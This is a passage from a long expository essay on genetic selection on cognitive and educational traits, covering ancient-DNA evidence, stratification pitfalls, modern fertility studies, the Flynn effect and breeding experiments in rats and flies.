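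The true genetic change could be much larger. If selection acted on ability itself, the variants missing from the score would have spread too, and the total change would be 0.17 SD multiplied by the ratio of heritability to the 5% that the score captures. The rise would be about 0.7 SD with a heritability of 0.2, and about 1.7 SD with a heritability of 0.5. If selection acted on something else, these larger figures don't apply. The rate for ability could therefore be from 0.0005 to 0.005 SD per generation, or close to zero if the variants had different effects in ancient conditions.

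Very weak selection would have been enough to raise the score by 0.002 SD per generation, since parents' scores need to average only 0.002 SD above the population's. If family sizes varied as much as in the earlier example, the score's correlation with number of children was about 0.003. A researcher would need to survey more than 800,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that weak in a single generation. At the faster rate of 4,000 to 2,000 years ago, the correlation would have been about 0.008, and the survey would still need more than 100,000 people. Ancient DNA can reveal selection this weak only because its effect accumulates over hundreds of generations.

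### Small shifts in many variants

Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection explains only 2.16% of the changes in variant frequency. Migration, chance and fluctuating selection account for the rest. Even that small share could move a score by most of a standard deviation.

A hypothetical score made of 1,000 variants, each carried on half of all chromosomes and worth one point per copy, has an SD of about 22 points. If selection moves every variant's frequency by one percentage point in the direction that raises the score, and chance moves each by seven percentage points up or down, selection accounts for 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, of the variance in frequency changes. But selection's effects all add up, raising the average score by 20 points, or 0.9 SD, while the random changes largely cancel and typically shift the average by only 0.2 SD.

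Among the variants with the clearest individual signs of selection, Akbari and colleagues found an excess of those that affect immunity, but no significant excess of those that affect behaviour or mental illness. This is consistent with the rise in cognitive scores, because the cognitive signals are spread much more widely across the genome. A few variants with large effects can dominate an immune trait, so selection on it is easy to see at single positions. The researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome to make the signals for test results, schooling and income disappear.

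### How selection on height disappeared

Just as weak selection on many variants can add up to a large change, a slight bias across many variants can add up to a large false signal. Suppose each of the 1,000 variants is one percentage point more common in northern Europe than in the south, but none affects height, and northerners are taller because of better food. A GWAS that pools the two regions without fully correcting for ancestry may wrongly indicate that all 1,000 variants raise height. Northerners will then have a "height" score 0.9 SD above southerners', and it will look as if selection had made them taller.

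From the early 2010s, several teams reported strong selection on height in Europe, using effect sizes that the GIANT consortium had estimated by pooling many separate studies. In 2019, *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg and colleagues) and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail and colleagues) repeated the analyses with the UK Biobank, a single study of much more uniform design. The evidence for selection shrank greatly or disappeared. Population stratification had produced much of it, and the signal was most sensitive to this bias when the scores included large numbers of variants with weak statistical support. Including these variants had seemed to strengthen the case for selection because each one added a little more of the same bias.

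Irving-Pease and colleagues later found that the north–south difference in height scores in Europe reflects differences in steppe ancestry rather than selection. Steppe migrants already had different height scores from the people living in Europe, and they settled unevenly across the continent.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, describes how the mistaken height result encouraged speculation that head size and intelligence might also have diverged recently. Reich had warned in an opinion article that geneticists might soon find substantial differences between populations in such traits. He was also a corresponding author of one of the 2019 papers that overturned the height result.

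### Testing the new result for the same error

Earlier work on ancient DNA reported rising cognitive scores but did little to guard against this kind of error. Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, calculated scores for 827 ancient and 250 modern Europeans and correlated them with the age of the remains. Scores for intelligence, education and height all rose from the start of farming onwards.

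The cognitive scores in the data of Kuijpers and colleagues changed most at two points. One was the arrival of farming, when people from Anatolia replaced or mixed with Europe's hunter-gatherers. Reich says European hunter-gatherers' raw scores for cognitive performance are about 3 SD below the modern average, early farmers' are near it, and steppe herders' are lower again, so replacing or mixing populations changes the average even without selection. The other large change is between the ancient and modern samples, and Kuijpers and colleagues acknowledge that the poorer quality of ancient DNA could explain part of it. Their study agrees with the 2026 result about the direction of change, but it is weak evidence that selection caused the change.

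Akbari and colleagues tested their method on height. A simple regression of the height score on date, without the relatedness matrix, appeared to give overwhelming evidence of change, with a P value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real trend.) With the matrix included, P was 0.21, which is no evidence of a trend. They also simulated a European history of migration and mixture without directional selection, and the method produced no false signals.

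These tests show that the matrix can remove the effect of migration from the ancient data. The weights in the scores are a separate problem because they come from GWAS of living people. Smith and colleagues, whose work Gusev describes, found that errors in a large GWAS of schooling track the genetic difference between northern and southern Europeans, and that the bias is visible in ancient DNA. The relatedness matrix should absorb a bias that tracks ancestry, but perhaps not perfectly. To correct for any remaining inflation, Akbari and colleagues also reran each score 100 times with the signs of the variants' effects flipped at random, but random flips do not reproduce stratification, because the errors it causes all point the same way.

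A better check uses effects measured in East Asia, since stratification in Britain should not cause a variant to be associated with schooling in China. Akbari and colleagues weighted the variants by their association with schooling in East Asians and still found that those with positive effects had become more common in ancient West Eurasia. The P values for the three tests were 7 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻¹². Reich says the team had been incredulous about the schooling result until they saw this. The East Asian associations carried over well enough to show the same trend, which partly answers Hawks's concern that associations measured in one population may not hold in another with different patterns of linkage between neighbouring variants.

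The family-based check provides weaker evidence. It uses direct effects on schooling, which stratification cannot distort, and all three tests again pointed to an increase, but with P values of 0.027, 0.015 and 0.029. These are only nominally significant, meaning they are not corrected for the number of traits examined. The three tests also use the same people and variants, so together they provide little more evidence than one test would. Family-based GWAS are still small, so a real signal of this size could easily look no stronger.

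The checks make it unlikely that stratification produced the whole rise in the schooling score, and the intelligence score shares much of the schooling score's genetic basis. The sizes of the changes are less certain. According to Gusev, in Tan and colleagues' data more than 60% of the effects in ordinary GWAS of cognitive function and income are unrelated to the effects within families, though a method less sensitive to simple stratification gives much better agreement. The income score therefore isn't necessarily the best measure of selection, even though it changed the most.

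Other studies cover too little to settle the matter. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a review by Mikhailova (2023), describes a comparison of ancient and modern Britons over the last 4,500 years that found selection on skin pigmentation but on none of 27 other polygenic traits. Those 27 traits were physical and metabolic, so the comparison neither supports nor contradicts the cognitive result. Mikhailova also cites an analysis of living Britons' genomes that dated a change in the direction of selection on the intelligence score to about 133 generations ago. At 29 years per generation, that is about 3,900 years ago, near the start of the period when Reich's team found the strongest selection.

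### What selection may have favoured

For most of the last 10,000 years, hardly anyone in West Eurasia could read. Akbari and colleagues stress that intelligence test results, household income and years of schooling could not have been measured in such societies. Selection must have acted on something people did or suffered at the time, and modern scores happen to reflect it.

The three social and cognitive scores may have risen because selection acted on metabolism. The variants that raise them overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and the risk of type 2 diabetes. One hypothesis is that storing fat helped hunter-gatherers through lean periods but became harmful once people produced their own food. The body fat score fell by 1.04 SD, while the intelligence score rose by 0.74 SD. If selection had acted only on body fat, the two would need a genetic correlation of about −0.7 for the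 fall to explain the whole rise. A weaker correlation would explain part of it.

Reich suggests another candidate, a tendency to plan ahead or put off rewards, though he calls this speculative. The genetic variants associated with more schooling are also associated with later first births in women, lower body weight and faster walking. Such a general disposition might help in one society and reduce the number of children people have in another. The latter seems to have happened in Iceland in the last century, where the genetic score for schooling fell.

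Akbari and colleagues tried to narrow down the target of selection by dividing the genetic influences on schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Both parts showed selection, with no significant difference between them. Reasoning ability is therefore still a plausible target, but so are persistence, health and the timing of births. The result fits Lande's equation, in which selection on one trait also changes every other trait that shares its genes.

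### Why the scores cannot rank living populations

Akbari and colleagues measured change over time within one part of the world, and designed their method to control for differences in ancestry. They did not compare the abilities of living populations, though the online magazine Quillette (2026) presented the study as a challenge to the view that differences between human populations are mostly superficial. Hawks describes a preprint by Alison Barton and others from the same team, who applied the method to 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia and found a similar pattern of evolution, with 40 variants under selection. Africa is harder to study because DNA survives poorly in warm climates.

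Comparisons of average polygenic scores between populations are unreliable. Most variants in a score do not affect the trait themselves but are correlated with nearby variants that do, and the strength of that correlation can differ between populations. A score built from a British GWAS also omits any variants that raise ability in another population but are absent from Britain. Stratification adds further bias, which can grow as the score includes more variants.

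Gusev shows how badly such comparisons can go wrong. He built a score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from a GWAS that had detected almost no heritability, so the score contained next to no genetic information about the condition. The averages of five broad population groups still differed greatly, with Europeans nearly 1 SD below the global average. When he instead used weights from the family-based half of the same study, four of the five groups moved to the opposite side of the global average.

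Gusev then did the same for cognitive performance, for which the GWAS had found real heritability. With ordinary weights, the European sample ranked highest and the African sample was in the middle, but changing one technical setting put the African sample last. With family-based weights, the African sample ranked highest, nearly 1 SD above the global average, and the European sample was in the middle. Someone who wanted a particular ranking could therefore get it by choosing the weights and settings. Gusev regards none of these rankings as correct.

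The same limits apply to the 3 SD gap between European hunter-gatherers and modern people, because it compares groups of very different ancestry using weights from living Britons. Even a perfect polygenic score would describe only genetic influences in the environment where geneticists measured them. Average test results can also differ between populations, or between generations of the same population, because of differences in schooling and health that no polygenic score includes.

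## Selection on education and test scores today

In the United States, Britain and Iceland, people with more of the genetic variants associated with longer schooling have had slightly fewer children than others over the last century. By itself, this would have lowered average education and test performance by roughly 0.04–0.06 SD per generation. But test scores rose by about 0.6 SD per generation for much of that time, because people's surroundings changed. Selection also may not act against ability itself, since Swedish men with higher test scores have more children than other men.

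### Counting the children of people with high scores

Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, note that researchers can now observe natural selection in humans at the molecular level as it happens. They apply the Robertson–Price formula to a polygenic score, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and measure fitness by comparing each person's number of children with the average for people born in the same year.

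Beauchamp, in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), studied 3,416 women and 2,571 men born between 1931 and 1953, all white participants in a survey of older Americans. Selection lowered the education score by the equivalent of 0.022 years of schooling per generation, or about a week. Correcting for the score's inaccuracy raises the estimate to about a month and a half.

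*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample, 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each extra SD of the education score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men had 0.054 fewer. Relative to the averages of 2.84 children for women and 2.73 for men, these differences should lower the average score by about 0.025 SD per generation.

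High scorers also had their children later, which matters even if they had just as many. Suppose two groups both grow by 40% per generation, but one has its children at 25 and the other at 35. After 175 years, the first group has gone through seven generations and is 10.5 times its original size, while the second has gone through five and is 5.4 times its original size. If both groups instead shrink by 20% per generation, the first falls to 21% of its original size and the second to 33%. Iceland's population was growing, so Kong and colleagues raised their estimate of the decline slightly, to 0.010 SD per decade, or 0.03 SD per generation of 29 years.

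The researchers checked their estimate from family sizes against the average genetic scores of people born in different years. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average fell by 0.018 SD per decade. But people with high scores live longer, and the researchers only collected DNA from 1998 onwards, when many low scorers in the oldest groups had already died. This made the fall look steeper than it was. Among people born since 1940, few of whom had died, the average fell by 0.012 SD per decade, which matches the family-size estimate within the margin of error.

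Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 Britons in the UK Biobank. Selection was acting on 23 of them, and generally favoured scores associated with lower earnings, less education and worse health. They used participants' sibling counts to measure how many children the previous generation had, and found a similar pattern. In a blog post, *natural selection whats the effect*, Hugh-Jones estimates that the education score is falling by about 0.03 SD per generation.

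The fourth study, Hugh-Jones and Edwards's *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024), used the same American survey as Beauchamp. It analysed 8,827 white participants and added their siblings and grandchildren. In all three generations, scores associated with more education tended to be associated with fewer children. For cognitive performance, Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimated a genetic change of −0.055 SD per generation after correcting for the score's inaccuracy.

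### Correcting for volunteers

The UK Biobank relies on volunteers, who are healthier and better educated than most Britons. This can bias the results because selection is stronger in some parts of society than in others. In the poorest fifth of the sample, the education score was falling by about 0.06 SD per generation, while among richer people it changed little or not at all.

A survey can underestimate selection if it has too few volunteers from the groups where selection is strongest. Suppose half of a country belongs to a group whose score falls by 0.06 SD per generation and the other half to a group whose score does not change. If both groups have the same average family size, the national fall is 0.03 SD, but a survey that draws only 30% of its volunteers from the first group would give an estimate of 0.018 SD. To correct for this kind of bias, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui gave more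 weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteer, matching the sample to the population on education, employment, health and several other features. This made their estimates of selection 48% stronger on average. Weighting can't correct for features that nobody recorded, and they expect any remaining bias to make their estimates too small.

### Correcting for noisy scores

A polygenic score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait, so selection changes its average less than that of the full genetic value. Let R² be the share of the trait's variance that the score explains, and h² the trait's heritability. Suppose a genetic difference worth 1 SD of the trait changes relative family size by the same amount, b, whether or not the score captures it. Measured in SDs of the trait, the score has a variance of R², so selection changes its average by bR². The full genetic value has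 a variance of h², so its average changes by bh². Researchers therefore multiply the change in the score by h²/R² to estimate the change in the full genetic value.

Measuring the changes in the score and the genetic value each in its own SD gives a smaller multiplier. The score then changes by bR and the genetic value by bh, so the multiplier is √(h²/R²).

In Iceland, the score explained 3.74% of the variance in schooling, and Kong and colleagues assumed that all genetic variants together would explain 30%. The square root of 30/3.74 is 2.8, so a fall of 0.010 SD per decade in the score implies a fall of 0.028 SD in the full genetic component. An extra SD of the score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured fall was equivalent to 0.038 points per decade. Multiplying this by the full ratio of 30/3.74, which is about 8, gives 0.30 points per decade, or nearly 0.9 points per generation.

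The two multipliers are easy to confuse. Hugh-Jones first multiplied the British figure of −0.03 SD by the full ratio, 8.9, and concluded that the genetic component was falling by 0.26 SD per generation. After a reader asked whether he should have used the square root, he revised the estimate to 0.09 SD.

The table converts all four results to the same units. The conversion assumes that schooling has a heritability of 0.4 in the United States and Britain and a standard deviation of 2.6 years in the United States.

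| Study | Trait | Genetic change per generation, in SDs of genetic value | Expected change in the trait, in SDs of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauchamp, United States | Schooling | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Kong and colleagues, Iceland | Schooling | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, Britain | Schooling | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Hugh-Jones and Edwards, United States | Cognitive performance | −0.055 | −0.04 |

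The last figure is equivalent to about 0.6 IQ points per generation.

All of these corrections assume that the variants missing from a score affect family size in the same way as the variants in it. Kong and colleagues tested this by building a weaker score, which explained 2.52% of the variance in schooling. The weaker score was falling by 0.0085 SD per decade and the better one by 0.0104 SD, a ratio of 1.22, as the square-root rule predicts. But both scores consist mostly of common variants, so this test has little bearing on rare ones.

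Rare variants may well behave differently. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* that rare variants that damage genes and lower intelligence also lead people in Britain, especially men, to have fewer children. Hugh-Jones compared 500,000 variants and found that their effects on schooling and family size were less closely related among the rarest quarter. He could not tell whether this difference was real, because the effects of rare variants are harder to measure.

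If selection acts differently on rare variants, the corrected figures are too large. Hugh-Jones and Edwards used a heritability of 0.51, from twin studies. Replacing it with 0.19, which Tan and colleagues estimated for the direct effects of common variants, reduces the calculated fall to 0.015 SD, or about 0.2 IQ points, per generation. Hugh-Jones and Edwards describe their estimates as "best guesses only".

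### Swedish men with higher scores have more children

The best evidence on tested ability points the other way. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) covers all 779,146 men born in Sweden in those years who lived to at least 45. The army tested nearly all of them at about 18 on logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability. Because the test was compulsory and the birth records cover almost every father, the study avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

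Men in the lowest of nine scoring groups had an average of 1.41 children, compared with 1.87 to 1.89 for those in the groups above the middle. An extra SD of test score was associated with about 0.07 more children. Dividing this by the average of 1.80 children gives a selection differential of 0.04 SD in men. If heritability is 0.5 and there is no selection in women, average ability would rise by 0.01 SD per generation, since fathers contribute half of a child's genes. Equally strong selection against ability in women would cancel this gain, and Kolk and Barclay had no data on women.

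Most of the difference is at the bottom of the range. Men in the lowest group were about twice as likely to be childless as men in the middle. The 2% who attended the examination but did not take the test, probably because of disabilities, had one child on average. Abdellaoui and colleagues see traces in Sweden's population registers of an involuntary sterilisation policy that lasted until the 1970s. The policy probably explains little of the difference, because the oldest men in the sample were only in their twenties when it ended.

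When Kolk and Barclay compared brothers, the association doubled to about 0.15 children per SD. Brothers share their parents, their home and usually their schools, so these cannot explain why the higher-scoring brother has more children. Ability itself could help men find partners and support families, but better health could also raise both test scores and the chance of becoming a father. The breeder's equation still requires the smaller, population-wide figure, because natural selection acts on differences across the whole population.

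The measured direction of selection depends on the age at which researchers count children. Among fathers, the lowest-scoring men had their first child at 27.6 on average and the highest-scoring at 31. Before the age of 30, low-scoring men had up to twice as many children as high-scoring men, but by 45 high-scoring men had more. A survey of men in their early thirties would therefore get the direction wrong.

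### Opposite selection in men and women

*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used a population register covering Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education averaged 2.14 children, and those with higher education averaged 1.74. The pattern was reversed in men, who averaged 1.64 children with only primary education and 1.98 with higher education.

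The most educated women had fewer children than the least educated, by about a fifth of the average family size, and the most educated men had more by about the same amount. Since children inherit equally from both parents, the two effects nearly cancel. But the register probably exaggerates the men's advantage, because it links a child to a father only if the mother names him, and Meitern and Hõrak suspect that the missing fathers are mostly poorly educated. Overall, there may therefore have been weak selection against education.

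The educated men's advantage appeared only among men born since the 1950s. In 1989, under Soviet rule, university-educated employees earned just 8% more than the average wage, so education made a man little more attractive as a husband. Education paid far better in the market economy of the 1990s, when many of these men were still having children.

Over longer periods, the direction of selection has changed for whole societies. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe a study of about 15,000 English wills in which the richest men before industrialisation left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. Later, across much of the world, richer people came to have smaller families. In several rich countries this now seems to be reversing, perhaps because women can more easily combine careers with children. These changes make it risky to project any of the rates in the table over centuries.

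### How the genes and the tests can disagree

Estimates of selection on education in Iceland depend heavily on the method. Each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.045 fewer children for women and 0.006 more for men. Combining the two sexes gives a selection differential of about −0.026 SD of schooling. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation predicts a fall of 0.008 SD per generation, but the genetic estimate is 0.044 SD, more than five times as large.

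The breeder's equation fails here because schooling and the genes associated with it relate differently to family size. Icelandic men with more schooling had slightly more children, while men with higher genetic scores had fewer. This could happen if money or family connections give some men both a long education and the means to support a family. In the earlier example of 100 parents, tutored high scorers likewise had more children than those who scored high because of their genes.

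The score also predicted family size among people with the same education. Among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that some of the variants affect long-term planning and the ability to wait for rewards, so carriers postpone parenthood whether or not they go to university. Selection against an education score is therefore partly selection against traits other than reasoning ability.

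Rare variants may help explain the Swedish result. A man with a damaging mutation may score very low on the army's test and remain childless. That contributes to a positive association between test scores and number of children, but polygenic scores don't capture this effect well because they are built mainly from common variants. Selection could therefore remove harmful rare variants while common variants that slightly lower ability spread in the same population.

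The Swedish men also differ from the people in the genetic studies. They were born later than most of the Americans, they lived in a country with generous support for parents, and the sample includes no women, in whom selection against education is usually stronger. The Swedish results show that higher ability doesn't always go with smaller families in rich countries, but they can't rule out a genetic decline in Iceland or the United States.

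### An economic explanation

Economists since Gary Becker have argued that higher earning power has two opposite effects on family size. Children become more affordable, which is the income effect. But time spent on them costs more in lost wages, which is the substitution effect. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui propose that genetic variants which raise earning power are under selection through these two effects. Their simplest model gives a person's satisfaction as

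U = u(Y) + aN, where Y = (1 − bN)W

Here N is the number of children, W is the wage, b is the share of working time that each child takes, and a is how strongly the person wants children. Income, Y, brings satisfaction u(Y), which rises more and more slowly as income grows. An extra child adds a and reduces income by bW. A higher wage changes the net benefit of that child by

d²U/dN dW = −b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y)

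The first term is the substitution effect and is negative. The second is the income effect, which is positive because u″ is negative, meaning that losing a pound matters less to a richer person.

Which effect is larger depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose the value of one more pound is u′(Y) = Y^(−σ). The two terms then sum to −b(1 − σ)Y^(−σ). If σ is 1, they cancel. If σ is 0.5, the sum is −0.5b at an income of 1 and −0.25b at an income of 4, so earning power reduces family size, but less among the rich. The reduction is larger when b is large, as it is for a single parent.

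British data fit these predictions well. Scores associated with higher earnings and more education were also associated with having fewer children. Selection was typically several times stronger in the lowest income group than in the highest, and it was also stronger among people who did not live with a partner. Differences in education accounted for about a quarter of the typical score's association with family size. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also considered whether attitudes to risk could explain the results, but adjusting for them changed the estimates by only about 2%.

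The American data support the economic theory less clearly. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found stronger selection among poorer and unmarried people, but no clear difference by education or age at first birth. They acknowledge that any theory in which educated people have fewer children would predict the overall pattern, so the better test is whether selection differs between groups as the economic theory predicts. Only some of the predicted differences appeared, so the theory is a plausible but not yet established explanation of the direction of selection.

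### Age at first birth

In Britain, selection on more than half of the scores changed direction when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared women who had their first child at the same age. This happens because women with higher education scores start having children later, which leaves less time for more. Once they have started, they may have as many children as other women or more, perhaps because they can better afford them.

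In Iceland, an extra SD of the score delayed a mother's first birth by 0.59 years. If each year of delay reduced family size by 0.15 children, the delay would account for 0.59 × 0.15, or 0.089 fewer children, slightly more than the observed reduction of 0.084. Among Icelandic women who started at the same age, the score had no clear association with the number of children. Very young parents account for much of the link between the score and family size. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers under 22 and fathers under 23, the score no longer predicted family size.

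The reversal does not mean that selection has stopped. Natural selection depends on how many children people have in total, and starting late can reduce that number. Comparing women by age at first birth also leaves out childless women. A woman with a high education score who has a child at 19 may be unusual in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if everyone started at the same age.

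### The forecasts of the 1930s

Concern about falling intelligence long predates genetic data. In *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937), the psychologist Raymond Cattell observed that children with many siblings scored lower on tests than children with few. He predicted that average IQ in Britain would fall by about 3 points, or 0.2 SD, per generation. But when he tested a new group of ten-year-olds in Leicester thirteen years after the first, their average was about 1.3 points higher.

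Scotland provided better evidence because it tested almost every child of a given age. It gave an intelligence test designed by Godfrey Thomson to 87,498 eleven-year-olds in 1932 and to 70,805 in 1947. Children from large families scored lower both times, a pattern that had led many psychologists to expect average scores to fall. But the average rose from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76, a gain of about 0.14 SD.

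Part of the mistake came from using surveys of children to infer how many children adults have. Suppose that half of all low-scoring adults have four children and the other half have none, while every high-scoring adult has two. Both groups average two children, so there is no selection. But the low scorers' children each have three siblings, while the high scorers' children have one. A survey of schoolchildren will find that low scorers come from larger families, because it misses the adults who had no children. In 1962, James Higgins, Elizabeth Reed and Sheldon Reed showed that including childless relatives removed most of the apparent disadvantage of high scorers in a large sample of Minnesota families.

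The forecasters also treated the whole gap between children from large and small families as genetic and did not allow for improvements in health and schooling.

### The Flynn effect and its reversal

James Flynn discovered the rise in American scores by comparing old and new versions of IQ tests. People who took both usually scored higher on the old version, because its scoring compared them with an earlier, lower-scoring generation. Kong and colleagues cite a rise of 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3.0 points per decade. Flynn later reported large gains in 14 countries. Proposed causes include longer schooling, better nutrition, fewer infections, smaller families and more practice with abstract problems, but researchers have not agreed on how much each contributed.

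The rise was far too fast for natural selection. Three points per decade is about 0.6 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, parents would have had to average nearly 1.2 SD above the population, roughly what would happen if only the top-scoring 30% of people had children. The genetic estimate for Iceland is a fall of 0.3 points per decade. If test scores in Iceland rose as fast as in the United States, environmental changes must have added about 3.3 points per decade to produce a net gain of 3.0.

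Environmental change can act faster than selection because it can affect nearly everyone at once, while selection works only through inherited differences. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz calculated that Americans born in 1951 had about six more years of schooling than those born in 1876, or roughly two more per generation. Beauchamp estimated the genetic loss at a month and a half of schooling per generation. In a review of studies covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. One extra year could offset at least one generation of the genetic decline in the Icelandic or American estimates, and possibly several.

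Since the 1990s, average scores have fallen in some countries, and some writers have blamed selection or immigration. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations with the army test scores of more than 730,000 Norwegian men. Scores rose among men born from 1962 to about 1975 and then fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points with each later birth year.

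Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared the test scores of brothers born in different years. Full brothers have the same expected genetic value regardless of birth order. If scores had fallen only because less able parents were having more children, younger brothers would have scored as well as older ones after adjustment for birth order. Instead, the differences between brothers showed both the rise and the fall in scores, so changes in which families had children or lived in Norway cannot explain most of the decline.

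A slow genetic decline could still be happening alongside the environmental one. A loss of 0.6 to 0.9 points per generation is 0.02 to 0.03 points per year, about a tenth of the Norwegian fall, and would be hard to detect among much larger environmental changes.

Results from newer studies are mixed. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023), Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon analysed the online test scores of nearly 400,000 Americans from 2006 to 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning, visual patterns and number series fell, while scores for rotating three-dimensional shapes rose. The participants were volunteers, and later ones may have differed from earlier ones or tried less hard. The Austrian scores mentioned earlier rose over almost the same years.

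### Larger estimates of decline

Some researchers have argued that selection is lowering intelligence quickly, a trend they call "dysgenic". The psychologists Richard Lynn and Marian Van Court estimated in 2004 that Americans' genetic potential for intelligence was falling by 0.9 IQ points, or 0.06 SD, per generation. This is about 50% more than the estimate of Hugh-Jones and Edwards, though close to the extrapolation for Iceland. Lynn and Van Court relied on a ten-word vocabulary test and assumed a heritability of about 0.7. Kolk and Barclay criticise them for including people too young to have finished having children, which exaggerates selection against ability because abler people tend to have children later. Lynn also estimated a worldwide decline from his own table of national IQs, but other researchers have widely criticised that table because many of its figures come from small or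 unrepresentative samples.

The psychologist Michael Woodley and colleagues proposed a far steeper decline in *Were the Victorians cleverer than us?* (2013). They compared the reaction times that Francis Galton measured in London in the 1880s with those in later studies. People seemed to have become slower, and because slower reactions correlate with lower IQ, Woodley and colleagues inferred a loss of about 1.2 IQ points per decade, or 14 points since Victorian times.

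Critics pointed out that Galton's visitors were not a representative sample and that his equipment differed from modern equipment. Electronic timers and screens can add delays, and a few hundredths of a second would be enough to produce much of the trend. Reaction time is also only weakly related to intelligence, so it could change for many reasons other than a loss of ability.

The size of the proposed decline is another reason for doubt. At 1.2 points per decade, ability would fall by about 0.24 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, parents would have to average 0.48 SD below the population. If family sizes varied as much as in the earlier example, this would require a correlation of about −0.7 between ability and number of children, so ability would explain nearly half of the differences in family size. The Icelandic, British and American data show no selection anywhere near that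 strong, and the Swedish correlation is positive. Harmful mutations accumulating at the rate Crabtree proposed would probably add far too little to make up the difference.

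## What deliberate selection achieves in animals and embryos

Biologists who breed animals for performance on a learning task or for larger brains have moved the average by very roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SD per generation, at least twenty times the 0.01 SD of the earlier examples. This selection often led to shorter lives, weaker young or smaller broods. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now also choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score for cognitive ability, which probably adds between one and five points to the child's expected IQ. Too few couples do this to change a population's average noticeably.

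### Rats bred for a maze

In 1924 the American psychologist Edward Tolman reported breeding one line of rats from those that did well in a maze and another from those that did badly. The two lines differed within a generation, but his scores were a rough combination of errors, running time and perfect runs. Robert Tryon continued the work with a maze that handled and recorded the rats automatically, which reduced measurement error and so made the scores more heritable.

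According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped after seven generations. Two normal distributions with so little overlap have averages about 3 to 4 SD apart, so each line's average had moved by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD per generation. *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) described a separate breeding programme at the University of Minnesota that had reached its sixteenth generation.

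In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode suggested that experimenters' expectations could also produce such differences. They told students that ordinary rats were maze-bright or maze-dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. But expectations cannot explain Tryon's result, because nobody handled his rats during testing. The difference between his lines was also far larger, and it grew over the generations.

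A better objection is that Tryon had not bred cleverer rats, since later tests showed that the bright line's advantage was specific to the maze. In 1949, Lloyd Searle found that the bright rats were more motivated by food and less motivated to escape from water, while the dull rats were more afraid of the apparatus. Hungry, calm rats will do well in a maze with food at the end, so a breeder who selects on maze scores alone will favour hunger and calmness as well as memory.

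The difference between such lines also depends on how the rats grow up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, reared bright and dull rats in three kinds of cage. The bright rats learned better only when reared in normal laboratory cages. The two lines did equally well after growing up in cages full of objects to explore, and equally badly after growing up in bare ones. The test may have been too easy to separate the rats from the enriched cages and too hard to separate those from the bare cages. Even so, a response to selection of 0.3 SD per generation in one environment need not appear in another.

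### Fruit flies that learn faster

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, used a less direct method to select for learning. In each generation, flies could lay their eggs on jelly made with orange juice or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the two jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. The researchers then supplied fresh jelly without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter, three to six hours after the quinine was removed. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a fixed preference for orange or pineapple did not help.

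At first, the flies showed no sign of remembering which fruit had been bitter. From about the fifteenth generation they consistently avoided it, and most of the improvement came within the first twenty generations. In his thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery calculates that by generation 23 better learning would have given these flies a 15% advantage over the control flies under the conditions of the experiment. The test measures where a whole group lays its eggs, not how well each fly learns, so we can't convert the gain into standard deviations.

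The selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. A single 45-minute session with quinine changed their choice of fruit, whereas control flies needed three to five sessions. Three hours after training, the selected flies still avoided the fruit that had been bitter, but the control flies had stopped avoiding it within two hours. With enough training, the two groups performed equally well when tested immediately.

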